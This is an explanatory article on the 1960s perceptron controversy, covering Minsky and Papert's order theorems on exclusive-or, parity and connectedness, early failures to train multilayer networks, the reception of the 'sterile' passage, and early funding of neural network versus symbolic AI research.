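# The Perceptron Controversy and Expert Consensus on the Limits of AI

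## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

The perceptron controversy was a dispute of the 1960s about how to build artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers worked on neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn from examples. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. The best-known neural network was the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced in 1958. Their rivals worked on symbolic AI, which seeks intelligence in programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. By the end of the 1960s most AI researchers believed that neural networks had no future. The field reversed that judgement in the 1980s, partly returned to it in the 1990s and gave it up after 2012.

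Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, produced the mathematical case against perceptrons. They published their theorems briefly in the paper *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) and at full length in the book *Perceptrons* (1969). Rosenblatt had a training procedure and a proof, the convergence theorem, that it would find weights that perform a task if such weights exist. Minsky and Papert started from the question of which tasks have such weights. They could find nothing on it in a large literature, and nearly all their theorems address it.

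### The machine in the book

The input is an image, a grid of squares that are either black or white. Minsky and Papert call the grid the retina and its squares points. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of the image, such as "the black points form a circle". A perceptron computes a predicate in two stages. First, a collection of feature detectors (the book's term is partial predicates) φ₁, φ₂ and so on each output 1 or 0 according to some part of the image. Then the machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold θ:

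output 1 if α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. It never touches the detectors, which the designer or a random generator has fixed beforehand.

The book's example is a seesaw with seven equally spaced places for pebbles. Each place has a detector that outputs 1 when a pebble lies there. The detector's weight is its signed distance from the middle, from −3 on the far left to +3 on the far right, and the threshold is 0. The weighted sum exceeds the threshold exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

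A perceptron with unrestricted detectors can compute any predicate, because one detector could compute the predicate itself and the weighted sum would only have to pass on the result. Minsky and Papert's theorems therefore concern perceptrons with restricted detectors. The two main restrictions are a cap on the number of points a detector depends on and a cap on the distance between those points. Rosenblatt's group mostly studied machines whose detectors were random functions of a limited number of points.

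The order of a predicate is the smallest k for which some perceptron can compute it using detectors that each depend on at most k points. A proof that a predicate has high order therefore rules out every perceptron whose detectors each depend on only a few points, whatever detectors and weights it uses.

The proofs simplify the problem by using only masks, which are detectors that output 1 when every point in a certain set is black. If xᵢ is 1 when point i is black and 0 when it is white, a mask is a product such as x₁x₂x₅, and "point 3 is white" becomes 1 − x₃. Multiplying out turns any detector on k points into a weighted sum of masks on those same points, so masks alone are enough. The order of a property is then the lowest degree of a polynomial in the x's that is positive for images with the property and zero or negative for all others. Complexity theorists still study this number, which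 they call threshold degree, in work such as *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019).

### Exclusive-or

Take an image of two points and ask for exclusive-or: output 1 when exactly one of them is black. Suppose each detector depends on a single point, so that the machine has a weight a for the first point, a weight b for the second, and a threshold θ. The four possible images impose four conditions:

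- both white, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first black, output 1: a > θ
- only the second black, output 1: b > θ
- both black, output 0: a + b ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no training procedure can find them. The two classes of image are not linearly separable, meaning that no single weighted sum and threshold can tell them apart.

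Adding a detector for "both black" gives the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals 1 when exactly one point is black and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or therefore has order 2, and a perceptron in the book's sense can compute it if one detector depends on both points. The familiar claim that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or is true only for perceptrons of order 1.

Another way to compute XOR is to add a hidden layer of units between input and output. One hidden unit computes OR (x₁ + x₂ > ½) and another computes AND (x₁ + x₂ > 1½). The output unit subtracts AND from OR and checks whether the result exceeds ½.

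| x₁ | x₂ | OR | AND | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of this was new in 1969. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute every logical function, including exclusive-or. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert themselves introduced the two-point case (exclusive-or with the outputs reversed) as an "almost trivial" warm-up for their method. The essayist gwern, summarising the sociologist Mikel Olazaran's interviews with the people involved, writes that neural network researchers were well aware of the limits of a single layer, and that drafts of the book had circulated for about four years before publication.

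### Parity

Parity generalizes exclusive-or to n points, with an output of 1 when the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order is n, which means that at least one detector has to depend on every point of the retina, however large the retina is. A perceptron therefore cannot compute parity by combining only local evidence.

The proof is short, and most of the other results use the same method. Suppose a weighted sum of masks, each covering at most K points, is positive for every image with an odd number of black points and negative for every image with an even number. (A small change to the threshold removes any exact zeros.) Shuffling the retina's n points doesn't change the number of black points, so the shuffled sum also gives the right answers. Adding the sums from all n! shuffles gives a total that is still positive for odd images and negative for even ones,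 so it also computes parity. In this total, all masks of the same size have the same weight, because each has taken the place of every other equally often.

If an image has m black points, the number of j-point masks that output 1 is the number of ways to choose j points out of m, which is m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)/j!, a polynomial of degree j in m. Since masks of the same size can share a weight, the total depends only on m and is a polynomial P(m) of degree at most K, the size of the largest mask. For parity, P must be negative at m = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n. P therefore changes sign n times and has a root between each pair of neighbouring whole numbers from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree K has at most K roots, so K ≥ n. Masks of up to n points are always enough, because any predicate on n points is a weighted sum of masks on those points.

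With three points the contradiction shows up in one line. Every polynomial of degree 2 or less satisfies

P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0) = 0.

Parity requires P(3) and P(1) to be positive and P(2) and P(0) to be negative, which makes every term on the left positive. So detectors that depend on one or two points cannot do it. Allow a detector on all three and the sum

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

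takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 for zero, one, two and three black points. A threshold of ½ finishes the job.

Researchers still use the averaging argument to study newer networks than the perceptron. In its general form, it shows that for any property that depends only on how many of the n inputs are switched on, the order equals the number of times the answer flips as that count rises from 0 to n. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses this result to derive a minimum number of attention heads, the components a transformer network uses to weigh parts of its input against one another. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) constructs attention layers that can compute such a property when the number of heads times the degree of a polynomial applied to their output is at least the order.

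### Weights that outgrow the problem

A perceptron that computes parity from masks also needs all 2ⁿ of them. If the mask on some set A were missing, blanking out everything outside A would make every mask that extends beyond A output 0. The remaining masks, which all have fewer points than A, would then together compute parity on A, but the theorem rules that out. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* contains a new proof of this result and a proof that the sign of every weight is forced, alternating with the size of the mask.

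Minsky and Papert also showed that a reliable parity machine needs weights that grow exponentially with the size of the mask. If the sum must be above 2 for odd images and below 0 for even ones, the average weight on masks of j points must exceed 2ʲ in magnitude. The three-point solution above fits this pattern. When doubled to give the required gap, its weights are 2, −4 and 8. At 20 points there are more than a million masks, and the weight on the largest is over a million.

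Three practical consequences follow. First, storing the weights takes n bits for each of 2ⁿ masks, which is twice the space needed to write down every odd image, so the weights do not summarise the data. The book's chapter *Linear Separation and Learning* makes the same comparison between the perceptron and a scheme that stores its whole data set. Second, training is slow, because building up the largest weight step by step takes at least 2ⁿ presentations of the all-black image. Third, the guarantee that training will find a solution loses much of its value. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a machine with finitely many settings could find a solution by trying them all, so what matters is speed. For some geometric predicates, the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

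The explosion depends on the choice of masks, however. A machine can instead use one detector for "at least one black point", another for "at least two", and so on up to n, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. On a retina of three points, the sums for zero, one, two and three black points are again 0, 1, 0, 1. This takes only n detectors, and the weights don't grow. Each detector depends on the whole retina, as the order theorem requires, and is itself a threshold unit, so the machine is a network with one hidden layer. Minsky and Papert published this construction in 1967. They called such devices Gamba machines, after A. Gamba, who had built some.

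### When simple properties combine

Minsky and Papert proved that joining two properties of order 1 with AND can produce a property whose order has no upper limit as the retina grows. In their example, the retina is divided into three regions A, B and C, and the two properties are "more black points in A than in C" and "more black points in B than in C". Averaging within each region turns the weighted sum into a polynomial in the three counts of black points, which must be positive exactly when the counts for A and B both exceed the count for C. If a fixed degree sufficed for every size of retina, a single polynomial would work for all whole numbers, and no such polynomial exists. This argument shows that the order grows, but not how fast.

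Minsky and Papert claim that some pair of order-1 predicates becomes arbitrarily hard for a perceptron under both AND and OR. Their proof has a small gap, which Bruce and Easdown (1992) noticed in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*. It gives one pair for AND and another for OR, without showing that the same pair works for both. Bruce and Easdown repaired the proof and got a stronger theorem, that for any number of predicates, some choice of order-1 predicates is hard under every mixture of ANDs and ORs. A Gamba machine can compute the AND with two hidden units.

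### Connectedness

Connectedness is a more natural task for a vision machine than parity. A figure is connected if any two of its black squares are joined by a path of black squares, each sharing an edge with the next. Minsky and Papert proved that connectedness has no finite order, meaning that for any k, no perceptron whose detectors each depend on at most k points can recognize it on a large enough retina.

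The proof uses a simpler predicate, which is true when each of m boxes of points contains at least one black point. If each box holds 4m² points, the order K of this predicate is at least m. Averaging over all shuffles of the points within each box gives a polynomial Q of degree at most K in x₁ to xₘ, the numbers of black points in the boxes. The next step is to substitute xᵢ = (t − (2i − 1))² and let t take the integer values from 0 to 2m. Q is zero or negative at each odd t, because exactly one box has no black points, and positive at each even t, because every box has at least one. Q therefore changes sign 2m times, but its degree in t is at most 2K, so K ≥ m.

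The proof uses an image with 2m + 1 rows. The odd-numbered rows are solid black, and the m rows between them can contain any pattern. The solid rows are connected exactly when each row between them contains at least one black square. A perceptron that detects connectedness would therefore also solve the box puzzle, so its order must be at least m.

A small case shows why an order-2 perceptron cannot compute connectedness. An image has three gap rows of four squares each, and six of these squares are black. The figure is connected if the rows hold 4, 1 and 1 black squares, but not if they hold 3, 3 and 0. Both images have six black squares in the gaps, six pairs of black squares in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. After averaging, the sum of any order-2 perceptron depends only on these three numbers, so it is the same for both images and the perceptron must misclassify one of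 them.

The order required for the box puzzle on n points grows roughly as the cube root of n. *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials* (2009) reports that later researchers proved an upper limit of about the cube root of n times a logarithm for the wide class of short formulas that includes the puzzle, so Minsky and Papert's bound for formulas of this type was almost as high as possible. While the 1967 paper was in press, Minsky and Papert raised the figure for connectedness itself to about the square root of n. On a grid whose opposite edges join up, they found that the order grows in direct proportion to n. They wrote that a perceptron for connectedness on such a grid of 100 by 100 squares needs detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points.

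An ordinary program can decide whether a figure is connected by scanning the image and tracing the outlines it meets, while storing only two positions. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, those positions take about 28 bits of memory. Parity is easier still, needing only one bit beyond the current position. Both problems are hard for a perceptron because it gathers all the evidence at once and then adds it up. Minsky and Papert said they most wanted to understand this contrast between parallel and step-by-step computation.

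### Detectors confined to a neighbourhood

One can require all the points of a detector to lie within a small distance of one another, instead of capping the number of points. This seems the more natural meaning of "local", and it leads to a second proof about connectedness that needs no algebra beyond addition.

The proof can be illustrated with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is loose, and if both go down, the top bar is loose. The figure is connected only when one link goes up and the other goes down, which makes the problem equivalent to exclusive-or. No detector reaches from one end to the other. When both links go up, the perceptron's sum must be at or below the threshold. Turning only the left link down must raise the sum above the threshold, and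 only detectors near the left end can cause that rise. Turning only the right link down must also raise it above the threshold, through detectors near the right end. When both links are turned down, the two rises add up, so the sum is above the threshold and the perceptron outputs "connected", even though the top bar is loose.

By the same reasoning, no machine of this kind can recognise an image with exactly one black point, wherever that point is. The cap on the number of points is much less restrictive here, because order 2 is enough. If the machine counts the black points and subtracts twice the number of black pairs, an image with m black points scores m(2 − m), which is positive only when m = 1. However, some of the pairs span the whole retina.

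### What perceptrons of low order can do

Minsky and Papert proved what perceptrons can do as well as what they can't, and some of the positive results are surprising. A figure is convex if the midpoint of any two of its points also belongs to it. A perceptron can therefore test for convexity with one detector for every pair of points, which outputs 1 when both points are black and their midpoint is white. It accepts the image if all the outputs are 0. Each detector depends on three points, so the order of convexity is at most 3. Solid rectangles and hollow squares also have order 3, although one would guess that comparing four sides takes at least 4, and the outline of a circle has order at most 4. Symmetry about an axis chosen in advance needs only order 2, while symmetry about any line at all "almost certainly", in Minsky and Papert's words, has no finite order. Even a perceptron limited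 to neighbourhood detectors can recognise triangles, by counting corners and rejecting any image with loose line ends.

Minsky and Papert warned that low order is necessary for a practical perceptron but far from sufficient. The perceptron that recognizes convexity has low order, but it needs a detector for nearly every pair of points whose midpoint falls on a grid square, which comes to millions of detectors on a 100 by 100 grid. Its threshold is so sharp that a single faulty detector can make its answer wrong, and a slight change in the definition of the pattern can make the method fail.

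### The scope of the theorems

In hindsight, Minsky and Papert's work reads as complexity theory. Lipton and Regan, in *Minsky the Theorist* (2016), describe it as the first strong lower bounds for a large class of Boolean circuits, more than a decade ahead of its time, and they think this is why so many people misunderstood it. The bounds hold only under their stated conditions.

Proved, for a single threshold unit on top of fixed detectors:

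- If every detector depends on at most k points, no weights compute parity on more than k points.
- If every detector depends on at most k points, no weights compute connectedness once the retina is large enough. Detectors confined to a small neighbourhood fail as well.
- Parity from masks takes all 2ⁿ masks, with weights that grow exponentially in the size of the mask.
- Two predicates of order 1, joined by AND or by OR, can have arbitrarily high order.
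- Convexity, several kinds of rectangle, and any exact count of black points have order 3 or less.

Not proved:

- Anything about networks with trained hidden layers. The 1967 paper contains the hidden-layer solution for parity, and what Minsky and Papert added about the remaining limits of such machines was conjecture.
- Anything about learned features. The limits on order do hold for all detectors of at most k points, wherever they come from, but a hidden unit with a connection to every point has no such cap, and no theorem concerns a procedure that reshapes detectors during training.
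- Anything about being nearly right. A perceptron fails to compute a predicate if it errs on a single image, and the images in the proofs are contrived. How often a perceptron would go wrong on ordinary pictures is a separate matter.
- Anything that a better training method could overturn. The theorems on order ask whether suitable weights exist at all, so backpropagation, the later method for training every layer of a network, leaves them exactly as they were, as Minsky insisted in a comment posted under his name on an internet forum. Whether a network with a hidden layer would learn parity by gradual adjustment of its weights is a different question, and the book's theorems do not settle it.

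## The step from proofs about one layer to a verdict on all neural networks

The theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) concern one trained unit on top of fixed detectors. Many AI researchers nevertheless came to treat them as a judgement on all neural networks, and Papert conceded in 1988 that his field had taken the book as proof that such networks were "universally bad". Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reconstructed how this happened from the papers of the time and interviews with participants. Researchers reasoned, roughly, that single-layer machines had proved limits and nobody could train a machine with more layers, so the approach was finished.

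Researchers agreed that a single layer was limited. In a 1961 survey of self-organising systems, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits and called them "extremely severe". A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs, 104 of the 256 functions of three, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Hawkins thought extra layers were the most attractive remedy, but he knew of no general method for training the units between the input and the output.

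Rosenblatt was just as open about it. His simple perceptrons grouped images by how much they overlapped on the retina, so a machine trained on a square at the left had no tendency to recognise the same square at the right. He also complained that they needed too many units, took too long to train, and couldn't pick out the parts of a complex scene.

### Three attempts to train more than one layer

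In 1960, Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff developed a single threshold unit called the adaline, with its own training rule. Their Madaline ("many adalines") sent the same input to several adalines and took a majority vote. Training changed the adalines' weights but not the majority rule.

This small addition already put the Madaline outside the theorems. If one adaline computes OR, a second computes "not both", and a third always outputs no, the majority is yes only when the first two both output yes, which is exclusive-or. Each adaline also received every input, whereas the theorems about order depend on a cap on the number of points per detector.

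If the right answer was yes and three of five adalines voted no, one of the three had to change its vote. Widrow's training rule picked the one whose weighted sum was closest to the desired answer and adjusted its weights. W. C. Ridgway, another of Widrow's students, found in 1962 that the procedure usually reached a solution when one existed. The group built a hardware version with 1,000 adjustable weights.

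The rule works because the vote is known in advance, so any adaline that switches from no to yes helps. If the second layer also has trainable weights, some of them may be negative, and then a switch to yes pushes the total the wrong way. Widrow proposed a procedure for this case in 1962. It first looked for the smallest set of changes in the first layer that would correct the output, and adjusted the second layer only if no such set existed. He reported success with three adalines feeding a fourth. But three units have only eight combinations of outputs to consider, while 66 units have about 7 × 10¹⁹, and the procedure was not guaranteed to work. "We tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran, adding that this failure, if anything, was why he left the field. In the mid-1960s he turned to adaptive antennas, where he could prove that a single adaline without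 its threshold worked.

Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain led a second group nearby, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Their machine, Minos, was the largest of the period. An array of 100 lenses made 100 copies of the input image, and each copy passed through its own photographic mask onto a photocell. The 100 photocell signals, reduced to ones and zeros, fed 66 threshold units through 6,600 adjustable weights. The first version had six output units, each taking a majority vote among 11 of the 66 threshold units. Minos therefore had one trained layer, between the fixed masks and the fixed vote.

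The masks replaced the random connections in Rosenblatt's machine. The SRI group took the idea from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that cells early in a cat's visual system pick out lines and other simple features. Minsky and Papert later gave similar advice, that a perceptron with detectors designed for a suitable task has a good chance of improving through training. The masks didn't solve Minos's problems, however. In one early test, the machine was trained to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides it still made about five errors per pass, and the experiment ended when the projector broke. The machine was tested only on slides it had trained on, so the test measured memory more than recognition. Olazaran found the published reports too incomplete to tell how good Minos was.

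In *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, a funding proposal from the SRI group dated March 1965, Duda and Nilsson (1965) told the US Air Force that the main questions about a single threshold unit had good answers: which tasks it can perform, how to train it, and how many patterns it can store. They said the theory of networks remained incomplete "despite considerable effort". There were many training rules, each with a plausible argument behind it, but proofs were hard to find. Duda and Nilsson asked for a year of simulations to compare the rules on the same patterns, including patterns held back from training. Within about a year, the group's main interest had shifted to Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbolic programs. Nilsson later said that he had still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought the group had gone "pretty much as far as we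 could go".

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons and treated the simple version as the beginning of a programme. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he described the perceptron as "first and foremost a brain model". He counted layers of units, whereas people now usually count layers of trained weights. His four-layer machine had an input layer, two layers of association units (his name for feature detectors) and an output layer. Detectors for the same feature at different places would all drive one unit in the second association layer, so the machine could recognise a square wherever it appeared. Block, Knight and Rosenblatt (1962) studied the mathematics of such machines in *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II*.

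The 1962 book has a section on "back-propagating" error correction, for machines whose detectors can change. The similarly named backpropagation, a later method, multiplies slopes from layer to layer, which would not work with Rosenblatt's standard units because they were either on or off and had no useful slope. Another section of the book argues that the correction procedure must involve chance. One reason is that if two hidden units start with identical connections, a rule without chance always changes them in the same way, so the network ends up with two copies of one detector.

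Near the end of the book, Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems. Several involve predicting how fast training proceeds, how likely a given machine is to be capable of a given task, and how long adaptive four-layer machines take to converge. Problem 4 is the training impasse, which he described as the need for an "efficient reinforcement scheme for preterminal connections", meaning the weights before the last layer. Problem 13 is separating a figure from its background, and problem 14 is forming abstract concepts and recognising spatial relations.

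Rosenblatt called problems 13 and 14 the "most baffling impediments" to progress. He described the first twelve, including problem 4, the training of hidden layers, as "mopping-up" operations in areas where some success was already possible. Problem 4 held the field up until the 1980s. Rosenblatt had badly underestimated its difficulty, and seven years later Minsky and Papert overestimated it.

Rosenblatt went on building machines until his death in 1971. According to a colleague at Cornell University, his last plan was for a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, called Tobermory after the talking cat in a story by Saki. It was supposed to recognize a mouse by combining its white shape, long tail and squeak, and then say what it was. Perceptron hardware filled a large room in his laboratory, but he never found a dependable way to train the layers before the last.

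### Why a threshold unit gives a training method nothing to follow

Widrow and Hoff's rule uses how the error changes when a weight changes slightly to move the weight in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work for weights feeding a threshold unit inside a network, because a slight change in them usually leaves the unit's output, and therefore the error, unchanged.

Suppose a hidden unit outputs 1 if the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If it has two active inputs with weights 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.3 and the output is 0. Raising the first weight to 0.21 makes the sum 0.31, so the output is still 0 and the network's error doesn't change. Once the weight passes 0.4, the output switches to 1 and the error jumps up or down. Smaller changes to the weight don't show that this jump is coming or whether it will reduce the error.

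In symbols, let v be an input, w its weight to the hidden unit, and u the weight from the hidden unit to the output. The effect of a small change in w on the output sum is

u × (slope of the hidden unit's response) × v.

For a step function, the middle factor is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the product doesn't show which way to move w.

A single layer avoids the difficulty because the training data give the correct output of each unit. If a unit gave 0 and should have given 1, Rosenblatt's rule raises the weights on its active inputs. Widrow and Hoff's rule instead compares the target with the weighted sum before the threshold. If the target is 1 and the sum is 0.3, the error is 0.7, and with an adjustment rate of 0.1 the weight on each active input rises by 0.07. The training data give no target for a hidden unit, so neither rule can adjust its weights.

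Removing the threshold from the hidden units restores the slope but makes the hidden layer redundant. If a hidden unit passes on the plain sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the output unit multiplies it by u, the result is (uw₁)x₁ + (uw₂)x₂, which one layer could compute directly. The network therefore needs hidden units whose response is nonlinear but continuous.

Others had already considered such units. Rosenblatt's book has a chapter on perceptrons with continuous and non-linear responses. Kesten's *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons* (1963), written for Rosenblatt's programme, replaced the response function in the four-layer analysis with one that runs between 0 and 1 and cannot rise faster than a fixed rate. Kesten used it to study convergence when the stimuli arrive in a random sequence, not to send an error signal backwards. With hindsight, the parts of a solution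 were available in 1963, since one group had smooth units in its mathematics and another had slope-following in its hardware. Nobody in the three projects seems to have combined them, and researchers who had committed to on-off units, as the digital logic and neuron models of the day encouraged, had no obvious reason to try.

### The "sterile" passage

Minsky and Papert discussed machines with many layers only briefly, on pages 231 and 232 of *Perceptrons*. They were attracted to the perceptron's linearity, its intriguing learning theorem, and its simplicity as an example of parallel computation, but saw "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to machines with more layers. They called for research to explain or overturn "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might prove a strong convergence theorem or find a deep reason why nobody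 could.

Minsky and Papert's word "sterile" could mean that layered machines would yield no good theory, or, more broadly, that they would be of no use. The virtues they list are mostly those that would attract a mathematician, and both outcomes they imagined are theorems, which fits the narrower meaning. But the wording allows either, and someone deciding what to work on or what to fund would naturally take the broader one.

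Two remarks just before the passage, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, show some of the reasoning. The first is that a network without loops, and with a limit on order at each layer, can compute only predicates of finite order. This is correct for a fixed number of layers. If every unit has at most 10 inputs, a unit in the third layer can depend on at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 points, so three such layers cannot compute parity on a retina of 10,000 points.

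The limit disappears if the number of layers can grow with the size of the retina. Parity on 10,000 points takes 9,999 exclusive-ors, arranged like a knockout tournament with 14 rounds. Each exclusive-or needs three two-input threshold units, so about 30,000 units are enough. A perceptron built from masks would need 2^10,000 masks. The deeper network has 28 layers, and nobody could have trained it in 1969. But since it can represent parity, the remaining obstacle was training.

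The second remark is that the "monster of vacuous generality" returns if there is no limit on order. This is also correct, because unrestricted units leave no limits to prove, as with a single layer. Minsky and Papert's method therefore could not establish anything about the machines that mattered most. Neither remark is an argument that layered machines would fail. As the passage states, that judgement rested on intuition.

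Some of the intuition came from experience. Minsky and Papert reported in the book's introduction that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, that the results were "generally disappointing", and that larger machines and longer runs usually didn't help much. They named none of these experiments. They wrote that most of the literature had no scientific value and that they would not usually name the works they criticised, so readers could not check how many of the failures involved more than one trained layer. Few can have, given what the three largest projects built. Minsky and Papert also denied in the introduction that they opposed machines that learn, and argued that fast learning requires a good deal of initial structure.

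The phrase has since become notorious, and O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That criticism is fair if "sterile" is read broadly, because later events refuted that claim. It is less fair given that the original sentence presents the judgement as an intuition for others to test.

### Replies from people who built the machines

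David Block, a mathematician at Cornell and Rosenblatt's collaborator, reviewed the book in 1970. He objected mainly to its focus on the simple perceptron, which he said an enthusiast would not consider typical. He wrote that researchers had studied it first because it was the easiest to analyse, and that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". In his view, the perceptron's convergence theorem was encouraging because it showed that even the most elementary network could improve with training, which suggested that richer networks with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer might do more.

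Block also questioned whether parity and connectedness were fair tests. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots, or which of the two spiral-like patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, and a model that outdid people at these tasks would have been a worse model. This is a good defense of the perceptron as a brain model, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a machine to tell one object from two. It also leaves part of Minsky and Papert's case unanswered, because people can answer both questions by counting or by tracing a line with a finger, and a perceptron lacks this kind of step-by-step computation.

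Block had less to offer on layered machines. He admitted that work on four-layer perceptrons had been difficult, and said that the systems might prove rich "once the mathematical tools become available". He listed papers by Rosenblatt, Stephen Grossberg and others, and concluded that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". That was accurate, but after a decade of work he could not point to one layered machine that had learned something useful that a single layer could not learn.

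Widrow's reaction was blunter. He told Olazaran that the book was good mathematics, but that it defined the perceptron narrowly enough to guarantee its conclusion, and that what it proved was "pretty much irrelevant" to the more sophisticated machines in his laboratory. The three-adaline solution to exclusive-or supports him on the mathematics. Yet Widrow had stopped working on neural networks several years before the book appeared because he could not train two layers. That difficulty was part of Minsky and Papert's argument, but they had not proved it, and Widrow had discovered it for himself.

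### Olazaran's reading

Olazaran describes the episode with two terms from the sociology of science. Interpretative flexibility means that informed people can reasonably read the same result in more than one way. Closure is the point at which a dispute ends because one reading has become generally accepted. Before closure, he argues, the limits of the single-layer perceptron could be a reason to drop neural networks or to study deeper ones, and capable researchers held each view. The judgement on multilayer machines was the weakest and most disputable part of Minsky and Papert's case. After closure, the dispute was largely forgotten, and their book seemed to have proved its case. By 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, could cite the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach.

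In a later article, Olazaran calls the reading that prevailed the "official interpretation" and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own funding and authorities. He takes the neural network revival of the late 1980s as further evidence that the question had been open all along.

His evidence for flexibility is strong because it comes from what Block and Widrow wrote and said, not from hindsight. His explanation of closure is harder to accept in full. He adopts the principle that a controversy settles which side is technically superior, so technical superiority cannot explain why the controversy ended. Applied strictly, this principle rules out in advance that one side had better evidence. But his own interviews suggest that evidence played some part. Widrow and the SRI group gave up by about 1966, three years before the book, and both gave the failure to train more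 than one layer as one reason.

The claims also differ in how much room they leave for interpretation. The theorem that parity has order n leaves none. People can reasonably disagree a fair amount about whether parity is a fair test of a pattern recogniser, and about whether the theorem applies to machines like the Madaline. The available evidence hardly constrained opinion on whether layered networks would ever succeed, and the fate of the approach depended on this question.

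### What the evidence supported in 1969

A careful observer would have accepted the theorems in full, and also that no dependable method existed for training two layers of threshold units, since three capable groups had looked for one and reported failure against their own interest. It was reasonable to expect slow progress too. Minsky and Papert had shown that training could take impossibly long even where a solution exists, and there was no reason to assume that hidden layers would train faster. Rosenblatt himself saw almost no way to approach the figure-background problem. A forecast that neural networks would produce little of practical value over the next five or ten years would have been sound.

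No result suggested that training more layers was impossible. Researchers knew that weights solving the hard problems existed, and they were looking for a procedure to find them. The search had been short, with little equipment. The SRI group did not have a digital computer on site until June 1964, and Widrow's reported success with two trained layers involved four units. The systematic comparison of training rules that Duda and Nilsson had proposed would have taken one small team about a year. The obstacle came from a specific design choice, the on-off unit, and anyone who asked why Widrow and Hoff's rule worked for only one layer could have traced the problem to that choice.

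The observer should therefore have believed that multilayer training was an open problem with poor short-term prospects. Without the word "sterile," the "sterile" passage makes nearly the same claim. Those prospects were reason enough for an individual researcher in 1969 to work on something else, but not for the whole field to abandon the problem. Widrow, for example, moved on, and his adaptive filters were later used to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

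## Money, rivalry and computers in the turn against neural networks

American neural network research lost most of its funding and two of its three main laboratories during the 1960s. The training impasse explains only part of this decline. A few groups can work on a hard problem for decades despite poor short-term prospects, if they have funding and students who think the work has a future.

Much of the evidence on the other points comes from interviews that Olazaran conducted around 1989, soon after the field had revived. The people he interviewed were recalling events more than twenty years old, and most had reputations at stake.

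### Funding

At first, symbolic AI had less money than neural network research. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched it. When Minsky and John McCarthy set up their AI project at MIT in 1957, they received a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Rosenblatt had more resources, because the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's research funder, was paying for a purpose-built machine, the Mark I perceptron, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. ONR also funded symbolic AI. Together with the Air Force, it paid for most of Newell and Simon's symbolic work until the early 1960s.

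The balance changed after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) opened an office for information processing. The figures below come from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, and from two people Olazaran quotes. Marvin Denicoff worked at the Office of Naval Research (ONR) from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, and Richard O'Brien headed the biological sciences division at Cornell, where Rosenblatt spent his last years.

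| Amount | From | For | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500, once | Rockefeller Foundation | Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | National Research Council |
| $40,000 to $50,000 | ONR | its usual level of support in the 1960s | Denicoff's memory, about 1989 |
| "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" | several agencies | Rosenblatt, at his peak | O'Brien's memorial speech, 1971 |
| about $770,000 a year | ARPA | AI research within Project MAC at MIT | a third of a $2.3 million budget, National Research Council |
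| $3 million a year for five years | ARPA | speech understanding, from 1971 | National Research Council |

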